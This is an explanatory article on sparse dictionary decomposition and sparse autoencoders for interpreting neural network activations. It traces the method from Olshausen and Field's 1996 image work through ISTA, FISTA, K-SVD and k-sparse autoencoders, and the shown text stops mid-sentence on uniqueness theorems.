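# Sparse dictionary decomposition of neural network activations: from sparse coding to Yun et al. 2021 and Cunningham et al. 2023

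## Activations as sums of a few directions

At each stage of its computation, a neural network's internal state is a list of numbers. Sparse dictionary decomposition rewrites that list as a sum of a few fixed patterns, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. The patterns come from a dictionary, a longer list that an algorithm learns from many recorded states. Researchers use the method because the individual numbers seldom have a meaning that a person can name, while the learned patterns sometimes do. For example, one pattern may be active on legal terms and another on words that begin with W.

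Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the method in 1996 to explain how the brain might encode natural images, and others later applied it to word vectors. Zeyu Yun and colleagues used it on the language model BERT in 2021. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used a variant of it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

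### The vectors inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then updates this vector in a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention carries information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can gain information about the noun it refers to. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. A common choice for this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative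 ones to zero.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it, the stream after layer i is

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where r₀ is the embedding. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the two Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, the stream has 512 and 1,024 dimensions.

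An activation vector is a list of numbers recorded at one layer for one token. It may be the residual stream or the activations of the MLP's neurons. Below, x stands for an activation vector and d for its number of dimensions.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role in the architecture. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Training does produce some alignment with the coordinates, but Cunningham and colleagues found the coordinates no more interpretable than random directions. There is more reason to expect an MLP neuron to have a meaning of its own, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

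### What single neurons respond to

Some neurons have a clear meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves, and others that detect dog heads from any angle. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a computation hard to trace, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each covers 25 pairings that nobody can examine separately.

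Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026) gives newer examples from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, where one neuron responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages and another responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

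It is harder to establish how common polysemantic neurons are. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model, then scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but the vast majority scored poorly. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* counts 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent, whose description captured more than half of the variance. A low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron may track one thing that GPT-4 missed or that people have no word for. Tests of polysemanticity can also overcount. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) examined neurons using words with several senses. In about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a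 flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did not involve different concepts. The test set consisted of ambiguous words, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary text.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. But Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron with two meanings can lower the loss even without superposition. Suppose four situations A, B, C and D are equally likely, each calls for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its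 probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

Recent work has also found neurons more useful than these examples suggest. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that preserves the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other component is set to its average value. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result, comparable to that of features from learned dictionaries. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix, where the coordinates again have no special role. Using the neurons themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller.

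*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched a Llama model of the same size for groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. One group, with six neurons in six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". The paper measures the group's effect with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Removing every neuron in those layers except the six and four others that matter on many kinds of prompt gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts. Small groups of neurons are therefore good units for some behaviours, but the method leaves most prompts unexplained, and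 a single neuron is too small a unit even in the "an" case.

### The decomposition and its three conditions

The alternative is to let the unit be any direction in the space of activation vectors, which amounts to any fixed combination of neurons. A single neuron is then the special case of a direction along one axis. Olah and colleagues proposed this definition in 2020, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes an increasing shift from neurons to features of this broader kind. Sparse dictionary decomposition makes the idea precise:

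x = Da + e

Here D, the dictionary, is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is a dictionary feature, a direction of length 1, and f₁, f₂, …, f_m denote the columns. The vector a holds m coefficients, one per feature, and e is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the sum misses. Written out, the equation is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m + e.

Some versions also add a constant vector. Any x satisfies the equation if e is large enough, so the equation is informative only with three further conditions.

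The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that m is greater than d. If a network uses more directions than it has dimensions, a list of only d directions cannot contain them all. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of up to 131,072 features for vectors of 512 dimensions. However, with an overcomplete dictionary, the equation does not determine the coefficients uniquely. With e set to zero, it gives d constraints on m unknowns, so if it has any solution, it has infinitely many.

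The coefficients are sparse, meaning few are nonzero for any one x. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition in *Position* that a single sentence involves only a few of the many concepts that a whole collection of texts may involve. Overcompleteness allows infinitely many solutions, but most of them use many features at once, so requiring sparsity rules them out.

The coefficients are nonnegative, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree, and one direction cannot represent one thing at positive weights and another at negative weights. The constraint also tends to produce zeros, because contributions with positive weights have fewer ways to cancel. Nonnegative matrix factorisation, which requires both weights and patterns to be nonnegative, has the same effect. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), writes that its results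 are often easy to interpret because they are sparse, but that the sparsity is sometimes insufficient and needs explicit control. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) also names sparsity as an advantage over methods without the constraint. Activation vectors can have negative entries, so for them the constraint applies only to the coefficients, not to the directions.

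The usual way to control sparsity is a penalty. For one activation vector, the quantity to minimise is

‖x − Da‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|), with every coefficient at least zero.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for smaller coefficients. The features need a fixed length for the penalty to work. Otherwise, doubling the length of every feature and halving every coefficient would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

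Counting the nonzero coefficients would be more direct, but minimising the count is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With 1,024 features, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. The L1 penalty is easier to minimise. It still produces exact zeros because it pushes a coefficient toward zero equally hard however small the coefficient becomes.

### Three directions in the plane

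A dictionary of three features in two dimensions is the smallest overcomplete one that shows all of this. Take three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three weights never changes the weighted sum. The vector x = (1, √3) equals 2f₁ + 2f₂, so it also equals (2 + t)f₁ + (2 + t)f₂ + tf₃ for every t. If negative weights are allowed, x can be written with one direction as −2f₃, which is the case t = −2.

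| t | Weights on f₁, f₂, f₃ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0, −2 | 2 | 4 |
| −4/3 | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 19 |

Every row rebuilds x exactly, and infinitely many solutions have nonnegative weights, namely those with t ≥ 0. Their L1 penalty is proportional to 4 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, so minimizing it gives 2f₁ + 2f₂. Without the sign constraint, minimizing the L1 penalty would give −2f₃, which uses fewer features but describes x as a negative amount of f₃. Minimizing the sum of squared weights, also without the sign constraint, would give t = −4/3, where all three features are active.

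When the minimisation weighs the L1 penalty against the squared error, the penalty also shrinks the coefficients it leaves nonzero. In this example, the best weights on f₁ and f₂ are both 2 − λ for any λ below 2. With λ = 0.1 they are 1.9, and the rebuilt vector is 5 percent too short.

### Finding the coefficients and learning the dictionary

The objective contains two separate problems. The easier one is to find the coefficients when the dictionary is known, which Bricken and colleagues call the inner problem. Measuring how far x points along each feature does not give the coefficients, because the features overlap. In the plane, the dot products of x with f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 1, 1 and −2, while the right weights are 2, 2 and 0. No fixed matrix can convert the dot products into the weights for every x. The vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃ have the coefficients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a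 matrix that gave these would give their sum the coefficients (1, 1, 1). But their sum is the zero vector, whose coefficients are (0, 0, 0). Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, obtained sparse coefficients that depend nonlinearly on the data by assuming that the coefficients follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The L1 penalty expresses the same assumption. With D fixed, the problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

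Learning the dictionary is harder. Given many activation vectors x₁, …, x_N, we must choose D and all N sets of coefficients together to minimize the total loss. This joint problem is not convex because D and the coefficients multiply each other. Many algorithms alternate between improving the coefficients with D fixed and improving D with the coefficients fixed. In *Learning Overcomplete Representations*, Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) contrast their learning algorithm with earlier work that looked for the best coefficients in a dictionary chosen beforehand. A low loss does not by itself show that the learned directions are the ones that generated the data, but uniqueness theorems give conditions under which sparse data determine those directions up to order and scale.

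An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. In a sparse autoencoder, that layer holds the coefficients. The network computes them in a single pass as a = ReLU(Wx + b), then reconstructs the input as Da. W, b and D are learned together.

Two older methods also represent vectors as sums of learned directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Only d directions in d dimensions can all be at right angles, so PCA finds at most d. Independent component analysis (ICA) does not require right angles and looks for directions whose weights are statistically independent and not normally distributed. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out that neither method allows more directions than the input has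 dimensions. Lewicki and Sejnowski present overcomplete learning, which does allow more, as a generalisation of ICA.

Suppose that each data point in the plane is a positive multiple of f₁, f₂ or f₃, with the three equally common and equally strong. The data then form three rays, which are easy to see in a plot. But the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out any axis, and standard ICA finds at most two directions in the plane, so it must miss at least one ray.

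### Observing a feature and intervening on it

A researcher can study a dictionary feature by collecting the texts on which its coefficient is high and describing what they have in common. The researcher can also intervene by changing the activation vector and letting the network continue from there. Ablation removes the contribution of feature j, replacing x with x − aⱼfⱼ. Activation patching replaces the coefficient aⱼ with its value a′ⱼ from a run on another input, which gives x + (a′ⱼ − aⱼ)fⱼ. Both interventions leave the reconstruction error unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

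Observing a feature's activations cannot show what the network does with it. OpenAI's researchers give the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or count sentences, and its activations could look the same in both cases.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied both kinds of test to 300 of the GPT-2 neurons that OpenAI had described, sampled from those whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64 percent of the test strings that fitted its description, and only 50 percent of the strings that activated it fitted the description. A description can score highly despite such errors because each score is based on ten text fragments, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, if a neuron is active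 only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the fragments will rarely include "2001", so the description can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

For the intervention, Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied. The neurons may still play a role, since removing any one of the six "an" neurons in Llama also did almost nothing.

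Bricken and colleagues ask that a researcher should be able to say when a feature is active and what it does later in the network, and that the two accounts should agree. The second account can check the first because the training objective uses only the activation vectors, not their effects on the network's output. It can also distinguish between decompositions that fit equally well. In the plane, 2f₁ + 2f₂ and −2f₃ are the same vector, so both have zero reconstruction error. Ablating f₁ from the first leaves (−1, √3), while ablating f₃ from the second leaves (0, 0). A network can produce different outputs from these two vectors, and a researcher can compare each with the output expected from the feature's description.

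## Sparse coding of natural images and its algorithms, 1996 to 2013

Simple cells are neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each cell responds to light and dark in one part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Physiologists had measured many of these fields by the 1990s. The fields are localized (each covers a small region), oriented (the cell responds best to edges at one angle) and bandpass (the cell responds to detail within a limited range of coarseness). In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether the statistics of natural images could account for all three properties.

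### Why PCA did not answer the question

Earlier attempts had used PCA. On 8 by 8 pixel patches of natural scenes, PCA gives 64 components that spread across the patch, and most don't resemble any known receptive field. The first few do look oriented, but the oriented edges in the scenes are not the cause. Each frequency of light-dark variation in an image has a strength and a phase, which is the position of its light and dark bands. Randomising the phases destroys the edges but keeps the strengths. PCA gives components that look the same for these scrambled images, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge is a relation among many pixels at once.

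Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Olshausen's later talk *Things we think we know, and things we should know* compared sparse codes with two alternatives. A local code uses one unit for each thing it represents, so 100 units can represent only 100 things. A dense code of 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but they are difficult to read out. A sparse code in which exactly five of the 100 units are active at a time still has about 75 million patterns, and each is easy to read out.

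*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) credits Mallat and Zhang (1993) with the idea of describing a signal using a few elements of an overcomplete dictionary. Their method, matching pursuit, takes the dictionary as given, whereas Olshausen and Field later learned theirs from natural images.

### The cost function and the two alternating steps

In the notation used here, x is an image patch, with one number per pixel, and the columns f₁, …, f_m of D are what Olshausen and Field call basis functions. They minimised

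‖x − Da‖² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + … + S(a_m/σ)],

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that makes activity spread over many coefficients expensive. They tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²) for S(u), and all three gave qualitatively similar results. The first choice is the L1 penalty. To see the effect of the second, compare the coefficients (1, 0) with (0.71, 0.71), which have the same sum of squares. With σ = 1, the first pair costs ln 2, or 0.69, and the second costs 2 ln 1.5, or 0.81.

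The coefficients could be negative, so one function could represent both an edge and the same edge with light and dark swapped. For natural images, Olshausen and Field used the logarithmic penalty log(1 + u²). Its slope is zero at u = 0, so it pushes a coefficient toward zero more weakly as the coefficient gets small, and the coefficients were rarely exactly zero. "Sparse" in this work means the distribution of each coefficient has a high peak at zero and heavy tails.

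Learning alternates between two steps. For each patch, the dictionary stays fixed and the coefficients change until they settle. Coefficient aᵢ changes at the rate

fᵢ·x − Σⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ)aⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ).

The first term measures how well the function matches the patch. The second subtracts what the active functions, including fᵢ itself, already account for, so if two functions overlap, the one that matches better suppresses the other. The third pulls the coefficient toward zero.

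After each batch of patches, gradient descent on the squared error updates the functions while the coefficients stay fixed. Each fᵢ moves in proportion to the average of aᵢ(x − Da), so it comes to account for some of the error that remains when it is active. To stop the functions from growing without limit, Olshausen and Field adjusted their lengths to keep the variances of the coefficients equal.

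### Ten photographs and three artificial datasets

The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. Olshausen and Field first filtered them to reduce the low frequencies, which hold most of the variance in natural scenes and would otherwise dominate the squared error. They then trained 192 functions, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They updated the functions after every 100 patches, and the functions became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

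Nearly all the learned functions were localized, oriented and selective for one scale, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. To compare the functions with cells more directly, Olshausen and Field measured how each coefficient responded to single spots of light at every position, much as a physiologist maps a receptive field. The resulting maps closely resembled the functions.

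| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 7.0 | 20 |
| Entropy of the coefficients | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits |

Kurtosis measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. The coefficients' kurtosis was already 7.0 with random functions, because inference makes the coefficients sparse whatever the dictionary. Only the further rise to 20 comes from learning. After training, the mean squared reconstruction error was 10 percent of the image variance.

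The functions matched the receptive fields of simple cells only approximately. They had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The corresponding figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and about 2. Olshausen and Field concluded that requiring a code to be sparse and preserve information is sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not establish that V1 minimises this cost, and the paper lists other algorithms that might give similar results. Its account also leaves some responses of simple cells unexplained, such as their preference for one direction of motion.

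Olshausen and Field also tested whether the algorithm recovers the components that generated its data. The results on photographs cannot show this, because the true components of a photograph are unknown, so Olshausen and Field made three artificial datasets. The images in the first were sums of a few active pixels, those in the second were sums of a few gratings (regular stripes across the whole image), and those in the third were sums of Gabor functions (short striped patches that overlap and are not orthogonal). Starting from random values, the algorithm recovered the components in all three cases. The third result matters most for neural networks, where features may also overlap.

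Lewicki and Sejnowski reported that Olshausen and Field's algorithm tended to break down when the noise was low or the dictionary was highly overcomplete. They traced this to how the algorithm approximated the probability of the data given a dictionary, which is an integral over all possible coefficients. Olshausen and Field had in effect considered only the single best set of coefficients. Lewicki and Sejnowski instead approximated the integral with a Gaussian around that set. They tested their version on points in the plane generated from three directions, and then from four. It found the right directions in every case, usually in fewer than 20 iterations, but estimated their lengths less precisely.

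### Overcomplete codes

The 1996 dictionary had fewer functions than the 256 pixels in a patch. The filter had removed the finest detail, so the patches had fewer than 256 effective dimensions, but the dictionary was still at most slightly overcomplete. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with clearly more functions than effective dimensions. Sparse inference then activates only the functions needed for the given image, so a unit's response is not a linear function of the pixels. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had seen in simple cells and yield predictions about how cells affect one another.

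In 2006, *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, by Lee, Battle and colleagues, examined two effects seen in V1 neurons, using a dictionary of 1,024 functions for patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Many V1 neurons respond less to a bar once it exceeds a certain length, even if its position and angle are ideal, and many of the learned functions behaved the same way. Lee and colleagues also measured the coefficients of 50 functions, first with each function's ideal bar alone and then with aligned bars added in the surrounding region. The coefficient fell for 42 of the 50, as responses do in V1, but by more than 10 percent for only 13. A low coefficient therefore need not mean that a pattern is absent, since other features may already account for it.

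### The nonnegative shrinkage step

Later work on neural networks mostly used the L1 penalty with nonnegative coefficients. The penalty's |u| term has a corner at zero, so ordinary gradient descent handles it poorly. The standard remedy is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) derives it for coefficients of either sign, and *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil, 2012) gives the nonnegative form.

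The problem is to minimise ‖x − Da‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_m) over nonnegative a, with D fixed. Let a be the current coefficients. The gradient of the squared error with respect to aⱼ is −2fⱼ·(x − Da). ISTA replaces the squared error by its linear approximation around a, plus a term that keeps the new coefficients close to the old ones, namely their squared distance divided by 2t. The number t is the step size. After this replacement the coefficients no longer interact, and each new value u minimises

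(u − v)²/(2t) + λu, with u ≥ 0, where v = aⱼ + 2t fⱼ·(x − Da).

The value v is where a plain gradient step would land. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = v − λt. If that is negative, the expression increases for all u ≥ 0, so the best allowed value is zero. The complete step is therefore

aⱼ ← max(0, aⱼ + 2t fⱼ·(x − Da) − λt).

Each iteration takes a gradient step, subtracts a threshold and sets negative values to zero. The total loss never increases if the step size t is at most 1/L, where L is twice the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

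As a numerical example, let the features be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and let x be (0.8, 0.6), which equals the third feature. The largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is 2, so L = 4 and t = 0.25. Let λ = 0.1 and let every coefficient start at zero. The dot products of x with the features are 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Multiplying them by 2t = 0.5 gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and subtracting λt = 0.025 from each gives the first row below.

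| Iteration | Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.373 | 0.270 | 0.480 |
| 50 | 0.182 | 0.124 | 0.720 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 0.945 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |

After one iteration, the reconstruction is (0.755, 0.56), which uses three features and misses x by 6 percent of x's length. The exact solution uses only one feature and misses by 5 percent because of the shrinkage. The remaining iterations hardly change the reconstruction, but they move weight from the first two features to the third, only because of the L1 penalty. Stopping early can therefore give a good reconstruction with the wrong features.

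### What FISTA adds

The slow progress in the table is typical of ISTA. Beck and Teboulle proved that its loss after k iterations exceeds the minimum by at most L‖a⁰ − a*‖²/(2k), where a⁰ is the starting point and a* is a solution, so halving this bound takes twice as many iterations.

FISTA, the fast version, applies the same shrinkage step at a different point. Instead of starting from the latest coefficients aᵏ, it first continues some way in the direction of the last change:

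yᵏ⁺¹ = aᵏ + [(sₖ − 1)/sₖ₊₁](aᵏ − aᵏ⁻¹),

where s₁ = 1 and sₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4sₖ²))/2. The factor in square brackets starts at zero and approaches 1, so a long run of changes in one direction builds up speed. The extra arithmetic is negligible, and the bound improves to 2L‖a⁰ − a*‖²/(k + 1)². In the example above, FISTA sets both unneeded coefficients to zero at iteration 25, where ISTA needs 96.

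Beck and Teboulle compared ISTA and FISTA by using them to sharpen blurred photographs. On a standard test image of a cameraman, the loss was lower after 100 iterations of FISTA than after 1,000 of ISTA. On a smaller image without noise, where they knew the exact solution, FISTA needed 275 iterations to reach the accuracy that ISTA reached after 10,000. Both algorithms solve the same convex problem, so FISTA is faster, but its final answer is no better. Yun and colleagues later used FISTA to find the sparse coefficients for BERT's activations.

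### Learning the dictionary

In 2002 Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, combined the sparsity penalty with nonnegative matrix factorisation, so the data and the dictionary must be nonnegative too. With D fixed, his algorithm multiplies every coefficient by a ratio:

aⱼ ← aⱼ (Dᵀx)ⱼ / ((DᵀDa)ⱼ + λ).

The factor is never negative, so the coefficients cannot change sign. The update also requires no step size, and Hoyer proved that it never increases the loss. All coefficients must start above zero, because a coefficient that is zero stays zero. The dictionary has no equally simple rule, so the algorithm updates it with a gradient step, then sets negative entries to zero and rescales each feature to length 1.

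Hoyer tested the method on images of 3 by 3 pixels built from ten known features: the six single horizontal and vertical bars, and four double bars. With ten components, nonnegative sparse coding found all ten features. Nonnegative matrix factorisation found the six single bars when it had six components, but with ten it did not find even all of those. Two single bars already add up exactly to a double bar, so learning the double bar does not reduce the reconstruction error. It does reduce the sparsity penalty. If every feature has length 1, the penalty is 2 for two single bars with weight 1 each, and 1.41 for one double bar with weight √2.

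The double bars were real features in this experiment, but adding a separate feature for a pair also lowers the penalty when the pair is two independent features that often occur together. The objective therefore favours short descriptions, which do not always match the underlying causes.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) generalizes K-means clustering, which represents each example by the nearest of K centres. The paper treats K-means as an extreme sparse code, in which each example has one active feature whose coefficient must be 1. K-SVD allows each example several features, up to a fixed number, with any weights. Each round first finds the coefficients with any suitable algorithm, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time according to their dot products with the part of the example not yet explained.

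K-SVD then updates the features one by one. For feature fⱼ, it takes only the examples that use the feature and subtracts the contributions of all other features. This leaves a matrix, with one column per example, that fⱼ and its coefficients should reproduce. A singular value decomposition gives the best approximation of this matrix by a single direction with one weight per example, and K-SVD uses that direction as the new fⱼ and the weights as its new coefficients. The update preserves sparsity because it doesn't add the feature to any example that did not already use it.

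Earlier methods kept the coefficients fixed while updating the dictionary. One, the method of optimal directions, directly computes the dictionary with the least squared error for the current coefficients. That dictionary is XAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of X are the examples and the columns of A are their coefficients. Aharon and colleagues point out that the update of Olshausen and Field would reach the same dictionary only after infinitely many small steps. K-SVD converges faster than methods that alternate between features and coefficients because it updates each feature together with its coefficients. But the joint problem is not convex, so none of these methods is guaranteed to find the best dictionary.

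Lee and colleagues kept the L1 penalty and sped up both halves of the alternation between coefficients and dictionary. Their method for the coefficients, feature-sign search, uses the fact that |aⱼ| is linear once the sign of aⱼ is known. The algorithm guesses which coefficients are positive, negative or zero, which leaves a quadratic problem with an exact formula for its solution. It then corrects the signs that turn out wrong and repeats. Every step lowers the loss and there are finitely many sign patterns, so it reaches the exact optimum after finitely many steps. For the dictionary, they solved an equivalent problem, the Lagrange dual, which has one unknown per feature. A dictionary of 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions then requires 1,000 unknowns instead of a million.

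On 1,000 natural image patches, with 512 features in 196 dimensions, learning took 260 seconds. Using gradient descent for the dictionary instead increased the time to 1,094 seconds, and also replacing feature-sign search with LARS, another exact method for the coefficients, increased it to 13,085 seconds. The dictionary of 1,024 features took about two hours to learn, and one of 2,000 features for patches of 20 by 20 pixels took about ten hours. Gradient descent on the dictionary had produced nothing reasonable after 24 hours. These two larger dictionaries had about five times as many features as dimensions, a far higher ratio than the 1996 dictionary had.

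### From iteration to a single pass

Even with a fast algorithm, sparse coding requires a separate optimisation for every new input. Denil notes that this is too slow for extracting features from each frame of a video in real time. One faster approach is to train a network to predict the coefficients. Gregor and LeCun did this in 2010 by stopping an iterative algorithm after a fixed number of steps and tuning its parameters to match the true sparse codes.

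Denil showed that a simpler encoder is already a crude form of sparse coding. Set all coefficients to zero and take one nonnegative shrinkage step with t = ½. The result is

aⱼ = max(0, fⱼ·x − λ/2),

which is ReLU(Wx + b) with W = Dᵀ and every entry of b equal to −λ/2. This is the form of the encoder in a sparse autoencoder, except that training can choose other values for W and b. The subtraction of overlaps begins only with the second step, when Da is no longer zero, so a single pass of this kind leaves it out.

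The omission did little harm to image classification. Denil encoded small patches with a dictionary of 1,600 features, varied the number of iterations, and trained a linear classifier on the results. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, many iterations of FISTA gave lower accuracy than one. This doesn't show that exact codes are worse, because he had tuned λ for a single iteration, but it does suggest that good classification is poor evidence that an encoder has found the right coefficients.

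Honglak Lee and others developed sparse autoencoders from 2007 onward, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Some early versions penalised a hidden unit if its average activity over the training set differed from a low target. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, object that this makes each unit active on few inputs but does not guarantee that each input activates few units.

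Their k-sparse autoencoder enforces the limit directly. It computes Dᵀx + b, keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the input from those k values. The encoder and decoder share the matrix D. Training adjusts the weights only through the k active units. The method has no L1 penalty to shrink the coefficients, and k replaces λ as the setting that controls sparsity.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which the single pass selects the right features. Suppose that x is an exact sum of k features of length 1 with positive coefficients, the largest being z₁ and the smallest z_k. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two features in the dictionary. The dot product of x with a feature that is truly present is at least z_k − kμz₁, because the others can lower it by at most kμz₁. For an absent feature it is at most kμz₁. The k largest values therefore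 belong to the right features if

kμ ≤ z_k/(2z₁).

The condition is demanding, since with ten equally strong active features, no two features in the dictionary may have a dot product above 0.05. If the strongest active feature is five times as strong as the weakest, the limit is 0.01. Makhzani and Frey argue that once the reconstruction error approaches zero, the learned features must be close enough to perpendicular for the selection to find the right ones. But in the example with three features, the error was low even though two of the active features were wrong.

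The guarantee also does not apply to their own experiment on natural images. They trained 1,000 units with k = 50 on a million patches of 8 by 8 pixels from CIFAR-10, for which the condition requires μ to be at most 0.01. With three colours, the patches have at most 192 dimensions, and a bound proved by Lloyd Welch implies that any 1,000 directions in 192 dimensions include a pair with an absolute dot product of at least 0.06. μ was therefore too large for the theorem to apply, although the selection could still have been correct. The autoencoder nevertheless learned localized Gabor filters, like those that Olshausen and Field had obtained with iterative inference.

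Small values of k caused a problem that later also occurred in sparse autoencoders for language models. In the first passes through the data, a few units became specialised and were selected every time. The others were never among the k largest activations, so they received no updates and stayed "dead". Makhzani and Frey avoided this by starting with k = 100 and lowering it gradually to 15 over the first half of training.

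The choice of k also changed the features, so their size depended on the sparsity setting as well as on the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, k = 100 gave small local fragments and k = 40 gave longer strokes. With k = 10, the features covered so much of a digit that they no longer divided it into parts. A linear classifier trained on the features had its lowest error rate, 1.35 percent, at k = 25, compared with 1.54 percent at k = 40, 2.10 percent at k = 10, and 7.20 percent on raw pixels.

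## When data determine the dictionary: uniqueness results since 2003

A dictionary can reconstruct activation vectors accurately with few active features and still contain the wrong directions. Since 2003, mathematicians have ruled this out under certain conditions by proving that the data determine the dictionary. Other theorems from this period treat the dictionary as known and concern only the coefficients.

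### Unique coefficients in a known dictionary

The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its features. It is the same μ that appears in Makhzani and Frey's condition. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if a vector has an exact code (a set of coefficients with no reconstruction error) with fewer than

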